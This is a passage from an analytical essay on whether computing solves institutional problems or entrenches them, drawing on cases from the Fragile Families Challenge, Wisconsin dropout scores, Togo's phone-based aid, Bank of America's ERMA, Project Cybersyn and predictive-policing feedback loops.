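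Ian Lundberg and colleagues followed this up in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) by interviewing 40 of the families at length. Some errors came from important facts that the surveys didn't cover, and some from events that had not yet happened when the children were nine. More computing power would not help with either of these, but it could help with a third source of error, which is that 4,242 families are too few for a program to learn complicated patterns.

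Newer models have done better with more data, though on a different task. Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on Danish records of jobs, incomes and illnesses covering millions of people (*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, 2024). The model predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and beat the next best method by 11%. This is a real advance, but half of the people in the test group had died, far more than in any normal population of that age. Death is also easier to predict from illness than eviction is from a nine-year-old's home life. It remains unclear whether the latest language models would do much better on the original six outcomes.

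### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Some outcomes are more predictable. For about a decade Wisconsin has scored its middle-school pupils on how likely they are to finish high school on time, using their test results, attendance, discipline records and background. Schools see the scores and decide what to do.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The scores ranked pupils well by risk. To find out whether the high-risk label helped pupils, the researchers compared those whose scores were just above and just below the cutoff for it. These pupils are otherwise nearly alike, so any difference in graduation should come from the label. The label may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

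A good ranking can also produce many false alarms. In *False Alarm* (2023), Todd Feathers of The Markup reported that nearly three-quarters of the pupils labelled high-risk graduated on time. As with sepsis and cardiac arrest, this is largely because the outcome being predicted is uncommon. Around nine in ten Wisconsin pupils graduate on time.

In Wisconsin, pupils who drop out are heavily concentrated in certain schools and districts. Perdomo and colleagues argued that the state could therefore direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools, using facts that officials had known for years, as by scoring individual pupils. This would not hold in a state where struggling pupils were spread thinly across every school. Their analysis suggests that Wisconsin officials already knew where to send help, but lacked a programme known to work and the money to run it.

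### Better predictions or more places

Perdomo developed a theory of this question in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024). It compares two ways of improving a service: predicting more accurately who needs it and making room for more people. An official should divide the gain from a small increase in capacity by the gain from a small improvement in prediction, then compare this ratio with the relative costs. If the increase in capacity does three times as much good as the improvement in prediction, it is the better buy as long as it costs less than three times as much.

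Suppose a service can help 50 households, and 30% of those it chooses are in severe need.

| | Households helped | Of these, in severe need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 50 | 15 |
| Better prediction, so that 40% are in severe need | 50 | 20 |
| 20 more places, with the share still 30% | 70 | 21 |

With better prediction, five more households in severe need get places, but five with lesser needs lose theirs. Adding 20 places instead helps six more households in severe need, along with 14 that have lesser needs.

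However, the last row overstates the benefit of expansion if the service already picks the households with the highest scores, because the next 20 on the list will be less needy on average. If only 20% of them are in severe need, the extra places reach four more such households, fewer than better prediction would. The two options are equal at 25%. Scale also favours better prediction, because software costs about the same for 50 households as for 50,000. A national service with 50,000 places would reach 5,000 more households in severe need through better predictions, and would need well over 16,000 new places to match that.

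How hard it is to get from 30% to 40% depends on the quality of the predictions. Unai Fischer-Abaigar, Christoph Kern and Perdomo studied this in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), using German data on long-term unemployment. They found that improving predictions helps most when the predictions explain almost none or almost all of the differences between people. In between, adding capacity usually helps more.

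A calculation shows why. Take 500 households, of which 50 are in severe need, and assume that both need and the predictions follow a bell curve. Choosing 50 households at random would reach five of those in severe need. Choosing them using predictions with an R² of 0.01 would reach nearly seven. An R² of 0.2, about the best in the Fragile Families Challenge, would reach 15, but raising it to 0.21 would add only a third of a household. Reaching 20 would take an R² of about 0.38, nearly double what 160 teams managed with almost 13,000 variables. With the R² still at 0.2, choosing 70 households instead of 50 would reach about four more of those in severe need.

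A service that chooses people at random or in the order they apply should probably start by collecting basic information about them. One that already has decent predictions should usually look at its budget before trying to improve those predictions.

### Phone data in Togo

Togo was in the first position in 2020. The government wanted to send emergency cash to people who had lost their income in the pandemic, but it had no register of the poor, and interviewers could not safely go from house to house. It first chose informal workers in and around the capital by the occupations listed in the voter register. To reach poor people in the countryside it needed another method, which Emily Aiken and colleagues describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022):

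1. Researchers used satellite images and survey data to estimate how poor each area was, and the programme focused on the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons.
2. They surveyed thousands of people by phone about what their households consumed.
3. They trained a model to estimate consumption from how people used their phones, such as the timing of their calls and their mobile money transfers, and applied it to the phone companies' other customers.
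4. The programme paid people in those cantons whom the model placed below $1.25 a day.

People signed up by phone and received the money the same way, usually within minutes. The charity GiveDirectly funded the payments, and nearly 140,000 people benefited.

The researchers checked the results against surveys and found that the phone method wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the government's options for choosing by area alone. It would have excluded 9% to 35% more than methods that rely on a complete social register, but Togo had no such register and would have needed years to build one. The phone method still missed around half of the poorest people in the areas it covered, and it could not pay anyone without access to a phone.

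The low end of that range is a small gain, and a government that has time should prefer the register. Togo did not have time, but it did have the money, the means to deliver it and broad agreement that the poorest should come first. The main thing missing was a list of who they were. Errors were also fairly mild for a system of this kind. A family wrongly left out went without a payment it badly needed, which is serious, but the system did not lead to accusations against anyone, as software for detecting welfare fraud can.

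### What the institution lacks

These cases suggest testing any proposal to solve a social problem with more computing by asking whether the problem stems from a lack of information or from a lack of resources and agreement. One way to apply this test is to imagine that the software works perfectly and ask what the institution would do differently.

With a perfect list, Togo would have paid more of the right people the next day. With equally good information, the teachers in Delhi would have known each child's level but could not have taught 40 separate lessons, so the software also had to do some of the teaching. Wisconsin's schools would have known exactly which pupils were going to drop out but would still have needed an effective way to help them. Weizenbaum's hungry pupil is an easier case because his teacher can ask whether he has had breakfast.

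The value of better predictions depends on how many of the people in need a service has room for. If 50 households are in severe need and the service has 50 places, perfect predictions would let it help all of them, so better predictions could make a large difference. If 500 households are in severe need, the service would still have to turn away 450, even with perfect predictions. Spending the year's money on software would then mostly change which families go without.

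Agreement is the hardest of the three to supply. In 1976 Roger Starr, New York's housing administrator, proposed speeding up population loss in the worst-hit neighbourhoods so that the city could concentrate its service cuts there. The remaining residents, several hundred thousand in the South Bronx alone, wanted the city to protect their homes. The two sides would have used a more accurate fire forecast to argue for opposite policies.

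## Whether computers preserved institutions that would otherwise have changed

The fire models helped New York run its fire department on less money without anyone first having to settle what was wrong in the South Bronx. Weizenbaum thought computers had helped American institutions in general in a similar way. People often said that the computer had arrived "just in time" for a society becoming too complicated to run by hand. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted the phrase and asked, "But in time for what?" He answered that it had saved social and political structures from enormous pressure to change, "at least temporarily".

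His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. After the Second World War, the volume and speed of work outgrew the methods of large institutions.
2. Without computers, these institutions would have had to decentralise, reorganise or give up some of the work.
3. Computers removed the pressure, so the institutions carried on much as before.
4. The institutions then built their work around computers until they could not manage without them.
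5. Therefore the computer was a conservative force.

If the first three premises are true, computers preserved institutions. If the fourth is also true, computers entrenched them as well, because an institution that depends on its computers is harder to change than it was before.

"Conservative" can describe the preservation of an institution's structure or of who holds power in it. A bank can keep every branch open while its head office takes decisions away from branch managers, or reorganise completely while the same people run it. In ben-Aaron's interview, Weizenbaum claimed that computers had been conservative in both senses, saving institutions "pretty much as they were" and keeping power where it already lay, or even strengthening it.

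### Cheques at the Bank of America

His main example in the interview was the system he had worked on. According to Medley's *A Plump Automatic Bookkeeper*, a chapter of a Federal Reserve history, Americans wrote 3.5 billion cheques in 1939, 8 billion in 1952 and 14.5 billion in 1960. Clerks sorted them by hand. Employment at financial institutions grew by 65% between 1946 and 1960, more than three times as fast as in the whole economy, but banks still ran short of clerks. Many closed at two in the afternoon so that staff could catch up.

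The Bank of America's problem was especially large because it had 495 branches by the end of 1941 and California was booming. According to the Computer History Museum's *ERMA Can Do It*, IBM and Burroughs were not interested in designing a solution, so the bank turned to the Stanford Research Institute. The institute developed ERMA, a computer system that read numbers printed on cheques in magnetic ink. It could post 550 accounts a minute, while a skilled bookkeeper managed 245 an hour. By 1966, twelve regional centres handled more than 750 million cheques a year for all but 21 of the bank's 900 branches, according to *ERMA* (Press, 2014).

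The first premise therefore holds up well for banking, but the second is much harder to establish. Weizenbaum suggested that banks might have had to decentralise or regionalise, and there is some evidence that people were considering this. In 1954 someone proposed regional centres where the Federal Reserve would process cheques, but the first ones opened only in 1972. The 18-year delay is consistent with computers having relieved the pressure in the meantime, but also with the Federal Reserve having had no particular reason to hurry.

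The Bank of America's history fits the argument less well. Its bookkeeping was spread across its branches until ERMA moved it to the regional centres. The system replaced 2,500 bookkeepers, mostly women, according to Pantelidou's *ERMA*, a study of its effect on the bank's buildings and organisation. Knowledge of customers that had belonged to a local banker became available to the whole bank. Other computers gave the bank's president, Clark Beise, a monthly report comparing each branch's business with its number of employees, according to Time's *Banking the Machines Take Over*. The bank did regionalise its cheque processing with the computer's help, which counts against Weizenbaum's claim about structure, but its head office also learned more about the branches, which supports his claim about power.

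Pantelidou argues that the workload had effectively stopped Bank of America from opening more branches, and that ERMA allowed it to expand again, with 238 new ones. Without ERMA, the bank would therefore most likely have been smaller, and other banks would have served the new suburbs. Weizenbaum could reasonably call that a kind of decentralisation, but it would have required no social invention. The bank could also have charged more for cheques or paid its clerks better.

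Europe had a real social invention in the giro system. The payer tells a central office to move money into the payee's account, so no cheque has to travel back to the payer's bank. Austria, Switzerland and Germany had all set up giro systems through their post offices before the First World War, long before computers. But a giro is more centralised than a network of banks exchanging cheques. If American banks had copied it, the absence of computers would have made payments more centralised, the opposite of what Weizenbaum expected.

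He also overlooked how much banks had to reorganise before they could use computers. The Stanford engineers first advised the Bank of America to file accounts by number, so that clerks would no longer have to reshuffle alphabetical files whenever a customer joined or left. This change needed no computer, which fits his remark that companies preparing to buy one often found large improvements they could make without it. Banks then had to agree on a common format for cheques, which had varied in shape and size. A committee sponsored by the American Bankers Association chose a code printed in magnetic ink in 1956, and by 1967 the code was on 98% of the cheques that the Federal Reserve processed.

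### Who could join the payment system

Automated clearing houses, which banks began to develop in the late 1960s to settle payments electronically, are a better example for Weizenbaum's argument. Commercial banks governed the clearing house associations, and the Federal Reserve operated most of the system. Savings and loan associations, which competed with banks for deposits, wanted to join. California's clearing house association would let them in only through an account with a member bank, and the Federal Reserve supported the banks unless Congress put banks and savings and loans under the same rules.

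Here the established banks used their control of a new computer system to hold back competitors, but the advantage did not last. The Justice Department sued two of the associations in 1977 and won, Medley reports, and in 1980 Congress opened the Federal Reserve's payment services to all deposit-taking institutions.

Computers probably helped the paper cheque survive. George Mitchell, a Federal Reserve governor, predicted in 1965 that it would largely disappear within a few years. In 1983, according to Berger and Humphrey's *The Role of Interstate Banking in the Diffusion of Electronic Payments Technology*, electronic payments still made up less than half of one per cent of all payments. Computers made cheques cheap to process, so banks had less reason to replace them, although customers were also slow to change their habits.

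If computers preserved the old structure of American banking, they did so for about a generation. In 1994 Congress let banks open branches across state lines, and the number of commercial banks fell from over 14,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 4,000 in the mid-2020s.

### Air defence and welfare

Weizenbaum's military example was Forrester's argument for using computers in air defence. Without SAGE, the computer system built for this purpose, the United States could have let local units fight with their own radars, or stopped trying to intercept bombers and relied on the threat of retaliation.

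Both ideas had powerful supporters. The Army's Nike missile batteries could track and attack aircraft by themselves, and the Army resisted putting them under Air Force control. Many Air Force commanders wanted to spend the money on bombers instead. People were arguing for the alternatives at the time, so the second premise has more support here than in banking.

It is less clear that air defence survived because of the computer. The command outlasted the bomber threat that SAGE was built to meet because it took on missile warning and because the Cold War sustained its funding. It might well have survived with telephones and plotting boards. The computer probably affected how centralised air defence became more than whether it continued.

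Weizenbaum also suggested that if computers had not made central administration of welfare practical, neighbourhoods might have run it, or someone might have thought of a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a set level. Milton Friedman had in fact proposed such a tax in 1962, and President Nixon proposed a related plan in 1969, largely designed by his adviser Moynihan. The House of Representatives passed Nixon's plan in 1970, but it died in the Senate, where some opponents found it too generous and others not generous enough. Computers had not removed the pressure for reform, and the plan failed for ordinary political reasons.

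### Rescue or continuation

The computer scientist Abbe Mowshowitz had a different objection to the "just in time" story, in which a neutral tool arrives just as record-keeping is about to overwhelm everyone. In *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* (1977), he argued that the computer was neither neutral nor a rescue. Factory owners had split skilled work into simple steps that machines could do, and large organisations were now doing the same to management. They used computers to tighten control from the top because they had been tightening it for generations.

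This version has the considerable advantage of not depending on a claim about what would have happened without computers. It also answers a complaint in *Wisdom and Machines*, Angus's (1979) review of Weizenbaum's book. Angus thought Weizenbaum described the effects of treating every problem as a technical one but could not explain why people keep choosing to do so. Mowshowitz's explanation is that it suits the managers who make the choice.

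He also used welfare as an example. He argued that because computers are good at tracking transactions, officials who set out to reform welfare end up controlling fraud and standardising reports. Caseworkers then spend more time collecting data and less with clients, and nobody asks what would make people less dependent on welfare. He conceded that clients might have a better chance of receiving benefits they were entitled to. He admitted that he was speculating about caseworkers, but argued that by the time hard data arrived it would be too late to do much.

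Some of his evidence was poor. To show that bigger organisations are not more efficient, he said that a Ford cost about a third of an assembly worker's yearly wage in both the 1920s and the 1970s, and that the cars were not appreciably different. But a 1970s Ford was very different to drive from a Model T. His prediction that computers would hollow out middle management was more useful, because researchers could test it.

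Weizenbaum's fourth premise, about dependence, does not by itself show that computers preserved institutions. *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008) quotes the passage in which Weizenbaum called the introduction of computers a possibly "irreversible commitment". In a published reply, the writer Kevin Kelly replaced the word "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage, and it read just as well. Kelly concluded that becoming indispensable is no reason to fear a technology. But his example also shows that dependence on a technology can go with radical change, since Europe came to depend on printing and few historians would say that printing kept the continent's institutions as they were.

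### Computing in 42 American cities

The best evidence on who gains power from computing comes from American city governments. Danziger and colleagues (1982) concluded in *Computers and Politics*, based on a large project at the University of California, Irvine, that computing tended to strengthen the people who already controlled a city's government. Kraemer and Dutton (1979) published detailed figures from the same research group in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*.

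In 1976 the researchers studied 42 cities, each with more than 50,000 people. All the cities used computers, but the researchers chose ones that differed in how much they used them and how they organised the work. Officials filled in questionnaires. Investigators also visited each city, interviewed people, wrote a case history and judged whether computing had raised, lowered or not affected the influence of each type of official. Two investigators usually covered a city, and they went back to the case history when they disagreed.

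Kraemer and Dutton compared five predictions about who would gain:

| Expected to gain | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| Professional managers | Gained in about 27% of cities |
| Planners and analysts | Gained in about 27% of cities |
| Elected politicians | Mayors gained in 19% of cities; councils gained in 5% and lost in 20% |
| All of these groups together | All used computers, but one group's gains did not go with another's |
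| Whoever was already in control | Mayors tended to gain where mayors were strong, and managers where managers ran the city |

The last prediction, which they called reinforcement, fitted best. Where an elected council hired a professional manager to run the city's administration, computing tended to help the manager. In larger cities, where departments had more independence, it tended to help the departments and planners at the top manager's expense.

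Computing seems to have changed at least one official's influence in around 80% of the cities, but usually not by much. Any given type of official regularly used the city's data banks, which held information about its people and economy, in only about one city in ten.

City councils are an exception to the reinforcement hypothesis. A council that hires the manager is formally in charge, yet councils lost influence far more often than they gained it. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that councils were already weak in practice. That may be true, but if "in control" means whoever ends up gaining influence, no result could count against the hypothesis. Planners are a less serious problem because, as Kraemer and Dutton pointed out, federal grants required more analysis and reporting, so planners were becoming more important anyway.

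The study's investigators judged a change over time from interviews done at only one point, and they knew who ran the city when they made the judgement. They also had no cities without computers for comparison. The study therefore supports Weizenbaum's conclusion about power but does not test his claim that institutions would otherwise have had to change.

In *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, Kling and Kraemer (1981) examined the balance between governments and citizens by looking at what more than 700 city and county governments used computers for. They found that computing served administrative efficiency and widened the choices of top administrators more than those of citizens.

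Alain Pinsonneault and Kraemer later tested the prediction about middle managers on 155 cities, in *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997). More computing was associated with fewer middle managers where senior officials controlled both computing and other decisions, and with more middle managers where control was more spread out. This supports reinforcement over Mowshowitz's view, which predicted the same decline everywhere. But Kraemer took part in all of these studies, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent groups would. Kraemer and Dutton cited some outside support, including Alan Westin's case studies of American agencies and Erik Hoffmann's research on the Soviet Union, where computers served the party leaders' existing goals.

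### Project Cybersyn

Unlike the city governments, which had settled arrangements that computing could reinforce, Chile's government in the early 1970s wanted to replace the arrangements it had inherited. Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the 1970 election, and by the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to the British management theorist Stafford Beer for help managing state-run industry. Medina tells the story in *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from her book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

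Beer wanted factories to keep their independence while the state kept an overview. His design worked like this:

1. Engineers chose a few production figures for each factory and set a normal range for each.
2. The factory sent its figures, ideally every day, over a network of telex machines to a central office with access to one mainframe computer.
3. Software estimated whether an unusual figure was a passing blip or the start of a trend.
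4. A warning went to the factory first, so that it had time to solve the problem before anyone above it stepped in.

The plan also included an economic simulator and a futuristic operations room for decision-makers.

The government never completed the system, and it made little use of the finished parts as Beer intended. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of critical notes on Medina's book, reviews each one. The software ran, but it produced results too late to give early warning. The operations room displayed slides hand-drawn by designers. Staff who noticed a problem alerted the factory, the central telex room and the project's director at the same time, so the factory lost its head start without any change to the software.

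Beer insisted that workers should control the system and that nobody could model a factory better than the people who worked in it. In practice, engineers did the modelling and managers supplied the figures. Members of the opposition called the project a new form of government surveillance.

When truck owners went on strike in October 1972 to bring the economy to a halt, the telex network helped officials find trucks, fuel and open roads. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. The network helped Allende hold out for longer. But according to the notes, the popular story that it broke the strike is wrong, since he ended the strike through a compromise that brought generals into his cabinet. The officials who coordinated the trucks also seem to have used neither the software nor Beer's theories, and telegrams might have done the same job.

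Flores came to believe that Cybersyn could not change the structure of Chilean society or solve problems such as inflation and the lack of foreign credit. Beer became more ambitious and wanted to extend the system to distribution and consumption. The coup of 11 September 1973 ended the experiment.

On the strongest reading of Weizenbaum, computers can only serve an established order. Cybersyn refutes that reading, because a government designed it to help run a new one. However, nationalisation came before the computer system, and the parts that worked mostly helped the officials at the centre, as the reinforcement hypothesis would predict. The project had one mainframe, a hostile opposition and less than two years, so it was not a fair test of whether computers could give workers power.

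### When computers spread decisions out

When cheaper machines removed the need to share one mainframe, many people expected computers to decentralise power. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), a study of American and European manufacturers by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that the effect depends on what the technology does. Software that gave plant managers and workers better information was associated with more local autonomy, probably because they could solve more problems themselves. Networks that made communication easier were associated with less autonomy, since people could more easily refer problems to their superiors. These findings are correlations, but they help to explain why both Weizenbaum and the optimists could find examples to support their views. ERMA gave the head office information that only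 the branches used to have, and Chile's telex network gave the central office a quick way to reach every factory.

Generative AI could work in either direction, because it can give a junior employee expert advice and can summarise that employee's work for a boss. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared. A company might respond by loosening the boundaries between its departments or by employing fewer people in each.

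A longer experiment found little sign of reorganisation. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon and colleagues gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen workers at 66 firms and followed them for six months. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers did not detect a change in the amount or mix of their tasks. This is roughly what Weizenbaum would have expected, since the technology relieved pressure and the organisation carried on. But the researchers gave the assistant to scattered individuals, so their managers had little reason to redesign anyone's job. Six months is also a short time in which to detect reorganisation, given that the Bank of America went to the Stanford engineers in 1950 and did not have its first production machine until 1959.

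## How delegated decisions become hard to change

Weizenbaum argued that people come to depend on large computer systems, and that this dependence helps make the systems hard to change. Such dependence is one of several reasons a delegated decision can outlast its usefulness. An arrangement becomes entrenched when something makes it harder to change than it would otherwise have been. In the extreme case, called lock-in, switching to an alternative is practically impossible. Path dependence is the broader idea that today's options depend on earlier choices, including small or accidental ones. A hospital may use one company's software just because a salesman happened to call in 2005, but it is locked in only if it has no realistic way to leave.

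Systems also last because they work well, so age alone is poor evidence of entrenchment. Better evidence would be that a system has become harder to abandon, or that the people in charge can no longer recognize reasons to abandon it.

### Code that nobody understands

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine might finish its task before people understood it. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but wrote, in a passage Weizenbaum later quoted, that criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that Moor discussed, replied the same year that a machine only carries out its programmers' intentions. But programmers may discover too late that they expressed those intentions badly.

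On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, sent out millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and incoming orders set it off. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which started the old function there too.

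Weizenbaum took the argument further in 1972. He thought that the large systems whose programmers had moved on would also last for decades:

1. Nobody understands how the parts depend on each other, so any substantial change is likely to break the system.
2. Too many people rely on the system for anyone to switch it off.
3. Staff can only add to it, which makes it still harder to understand.

He concluded that the rules inside such a system become "immune to change". His example was the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked or could replace. People filter what they inherit because each generation must relearn it, but he feared that these systems would only grow as they passed from one generation to the next.

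Old code is expensive to change, though not immune to change. In the early 2020s the US tax service still kept taxpayers' accounts in a system from the 1960s. But in the late 1990s organisations around the world repaired programs of a similar age, which stored years as two digits and would have misread the year 2000. Institutions paid for this work, which cost hundreds of billions of dollars by common estimates, once they had a deadline they could not move. Many of the original programmers had retired, but few serious failures followed.

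Language models make old software easier to change, because they can read old code and explain it. Morgan Stanley told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that a tool built on OpenAI's models had processed nine million lines of old code that year and saved the bank's developers 280,000 hours. These are the bank's own figures, but even a fraction of that saving would make many abandoned repairs affordable.

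Staff can use an AI model to find out that a benefits program treats claims from before 1994 differently, but the code may not show whether the reason was a law, a court settlement or a mistake. A rewritten program is also hard to test, because even 30 yes-or-no facts about a claimant can combine in over a billion ways. An agency can run the old and new programs side by side on real claims and investigate every difference, which should catch the common errors but could miss rare ones. If AI writes code faster than staff can read it, the agency may also end up with a new system that nobody understands.

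A program that learned from data can be easy to replace even if it has no readable rules. Hospitals have moved to the second version of Epic's sepsis model without anyone having to explain every prediction made by the first. Opacity seems to entrench a system mainly when other systems depend on its exact behaviour, and much less when an institution can test a replacement on the same cases and swap it in.

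### Early leads that grow

Even when everyone understands a system, its users can also keep it in place. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

Imagine ambulance services buying dispatch software. City services prefer program A and rural services prefer program B. Every earlier customer adds one point to a program's value, because more staff know how to use it and customers have found more of its faults. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of earlier customers, the values are:

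| | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City service | 10 + *a* | 6 + *b* |
| Rural service | 6 + *a* | 10 + *b* |

At first each service buys the program it prefers, A for city services and B for rural ones. But suppose more city services happen to buy early, so that A has seven customers and B has two. The next rural service would get 13 points from A and 12 from B, so it buys A. City services still prefer A, so nobody buys B from then on. If the next buyer is always equally likely to be a city or a rural service, one program will take over after 25 customers on average, and which one depends on chance.

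The program that wins can be the worse one. Suppose now that all customers are alike, and that A is worth 10 points plus one for each of its earlier buyers, while B is worth 4 plus three for each of its own. Every customer buys A, because it is worth more than B when they choose. The eleventh gets 20 points, but would have got 34 from B if the first ten had bought B.

Lock-in depends on how much more valuable a program becomes as other customers adopt it. In the first example, if other customers could never add more than three points to a program's value, no lead could outweigh a four-point preference for its rival, and both programs would survive.

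Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a more general objection. The usual example of a bad technology that won was the QWERTY keyboard, but in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they found little reliable evidence that its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, was better. They also argued that if a better technology is worth more than the cost of switching, someone can make money by organising the switch. In the second example, B's seller could win the market at the start by paying the first customer just over six points and the second just over three, about nine in total. After ten customers have bought A, the seller would have to pay the next six about 51 points between them. The switch may still be worth making, but it would cost more than five times as much as winning the market at the start.

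Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that fewer people can profit from organising a switch in politics than in a market. Political institutions take a lot of work to set up, people learn to work within them, and each person's best choice depends on what others do, so early arrangements gain an advantage much as Arthur's technologies do. The forces that might correct a bad arrangement are also weaker. It is often unclear whether a policy is failing, because there are no prices or competitors to reveal it. Politicians who take the political risk of a reform may have left office before it helps anyone. Those in power can rewrite the rules to favour themselves, and founders often deliberately make institutions hard to change.

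A welfare agency that adopts a scoring program could find it hard to replace. The agency trains its staff, redesigns its forms and shares the scores with other agencies, which then build their own procedures around the scores. A minister who replaces the program has to pay for new training and risk a chaotic first year, while her successor gets the benefit.

There is limited direct evidence that switching costs keep organisations using old decision software. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model three years after a better version came out, which is consistent with switching costs but could also be due to neglect.

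A single authority can change an established rule even when everyone has a strong reason to follow it as long as others do. Drivers need to use the same side of the road as everyone else, and in a 1955 referendum 83% of Swedish voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament later decided to switch anyway, and on 3 September 1967 the whole country moved to the right. The United States was similarly able to replace the MELD formula for liver transplants twice because one national system sets the rules for every hospital.

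### Records that confirm the decision

A bad rule is harder to detect when it determines which data people collect. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Police patrols create a similar problem, because officers find crimes mostly where they patrol.

PredPol, a program that several American police forces used, predicted crime with a model borrowed from seismology. Each recorded crime raised the expected rate of crime nearby, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the effect faded with time. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the explanation that this works better for earthquakes because seismographs are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens.

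*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback between police records and patrols with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B, each represented by a colour. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If he finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. The urn represents the police record, and the proportion of each colour represents the department's belief about where crime happens.

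Suppose the areas are identical, the officer finds a crime on every visit, and the urn starts with one ball for each area. On the first day he happens to go to A, so the urn now holds two A balls and one B ball, and his chance of going to A the next day is 67%. If he does, the chance rises to 75%. A visit to B on the third day would lower it to 60%, and a visit to A on the fourth would raise it to 67%. Over time the proportion of A balls settles, but it can settle at any value between 0 and 100%. Starting with one ball each, there is an even chance that one of the two identical areas ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

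If the areas differ at all, the result is worse. Ensign and colleagues proved that when a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the urn eventually sends the officer only to B. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a department has 100 patrols a month, splits them evenly at first, and then divides them in proportion to the crimes found in the previous month:

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
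| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 11 | 27.8 | 72.2 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| 26 | 8.4 | 91.6 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| 51 | 0.8 | 99.2 | 0.1 | 10.9 |

Because the first month's patrols were equal, the second month's split exactly matches B's 52.4% share of the crime. After that, the department mistakes the effect of B's extra patrols for extra crime. By the end of the second year, its records appear to show ten times as much crime in B as in A, and anyone who proposed moving patrols back to A would seem to be ignoring the evidence.

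The proposed correction is to discard some records of the crimes that officers find, and more of them in places that get more patrols. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime rates, but A gets 90 patrols and B gets 10. If 10% of patrols find a crime, officers record nine crimes in A and one in B. The department keeps, on average, one in ten of A's records and nine in ten of B's, so both areas average 0.9 recorded crimes. The department doesn't need access to the inner workings of its prediction software, because it changes only the data that goes in.

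Ensign and colleagues tried this with figures on drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the area with the most and seven in another area chosen at random, a ratio of 87 to 1. The ratio of actual drug use, estimated from public health data, was about 1.6 to 1. A fair split would have sent 61% of patrols to the first area, but the urn model sent nearly all of them there. The correction brought the share close to 61%. When the researchers simulated PredPol itself, its allocations varied greatly from run to run. The correction brought them much closer to the right level, though they remained noisy.

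Residents' reports weaken the loop, because people can call the police from places without patrols. If the department in the example of A and B gives equal weight to residents' reports and crimes officers find, the paper's formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. But this calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, which they don't.

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which the software predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims reported less crime. Their own simulation of Baltimore compared predictive software with ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses simpler statistics to find high-crime areas. Both methods produced feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, the predictive software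 was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases the bias sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. A police force that returned to ordinary hot-spot policing could therefore still have feedback loops.

There is less evidence from real patrols. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) report a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when software chose the hot spots with days when human analysts did. They found no significant difference in the racial pattern of arrests. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol, and the trial did not test the effects of a department relying on the software for years, which is when a feedback loop would matter most.

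This kind of loop breaks down if the department has information that doesn't depend on its own decisions. Surveys of crime victims can provide this, as can a few patrols sent to random places. Randomised trials can also show whether patrols guided by predictions achieve anything. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime from predictive software. The department's ordinary records could not have shown whether the software reduced crime, because a patrol that finds crime makes the prediction look successful.

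### Skills that fade

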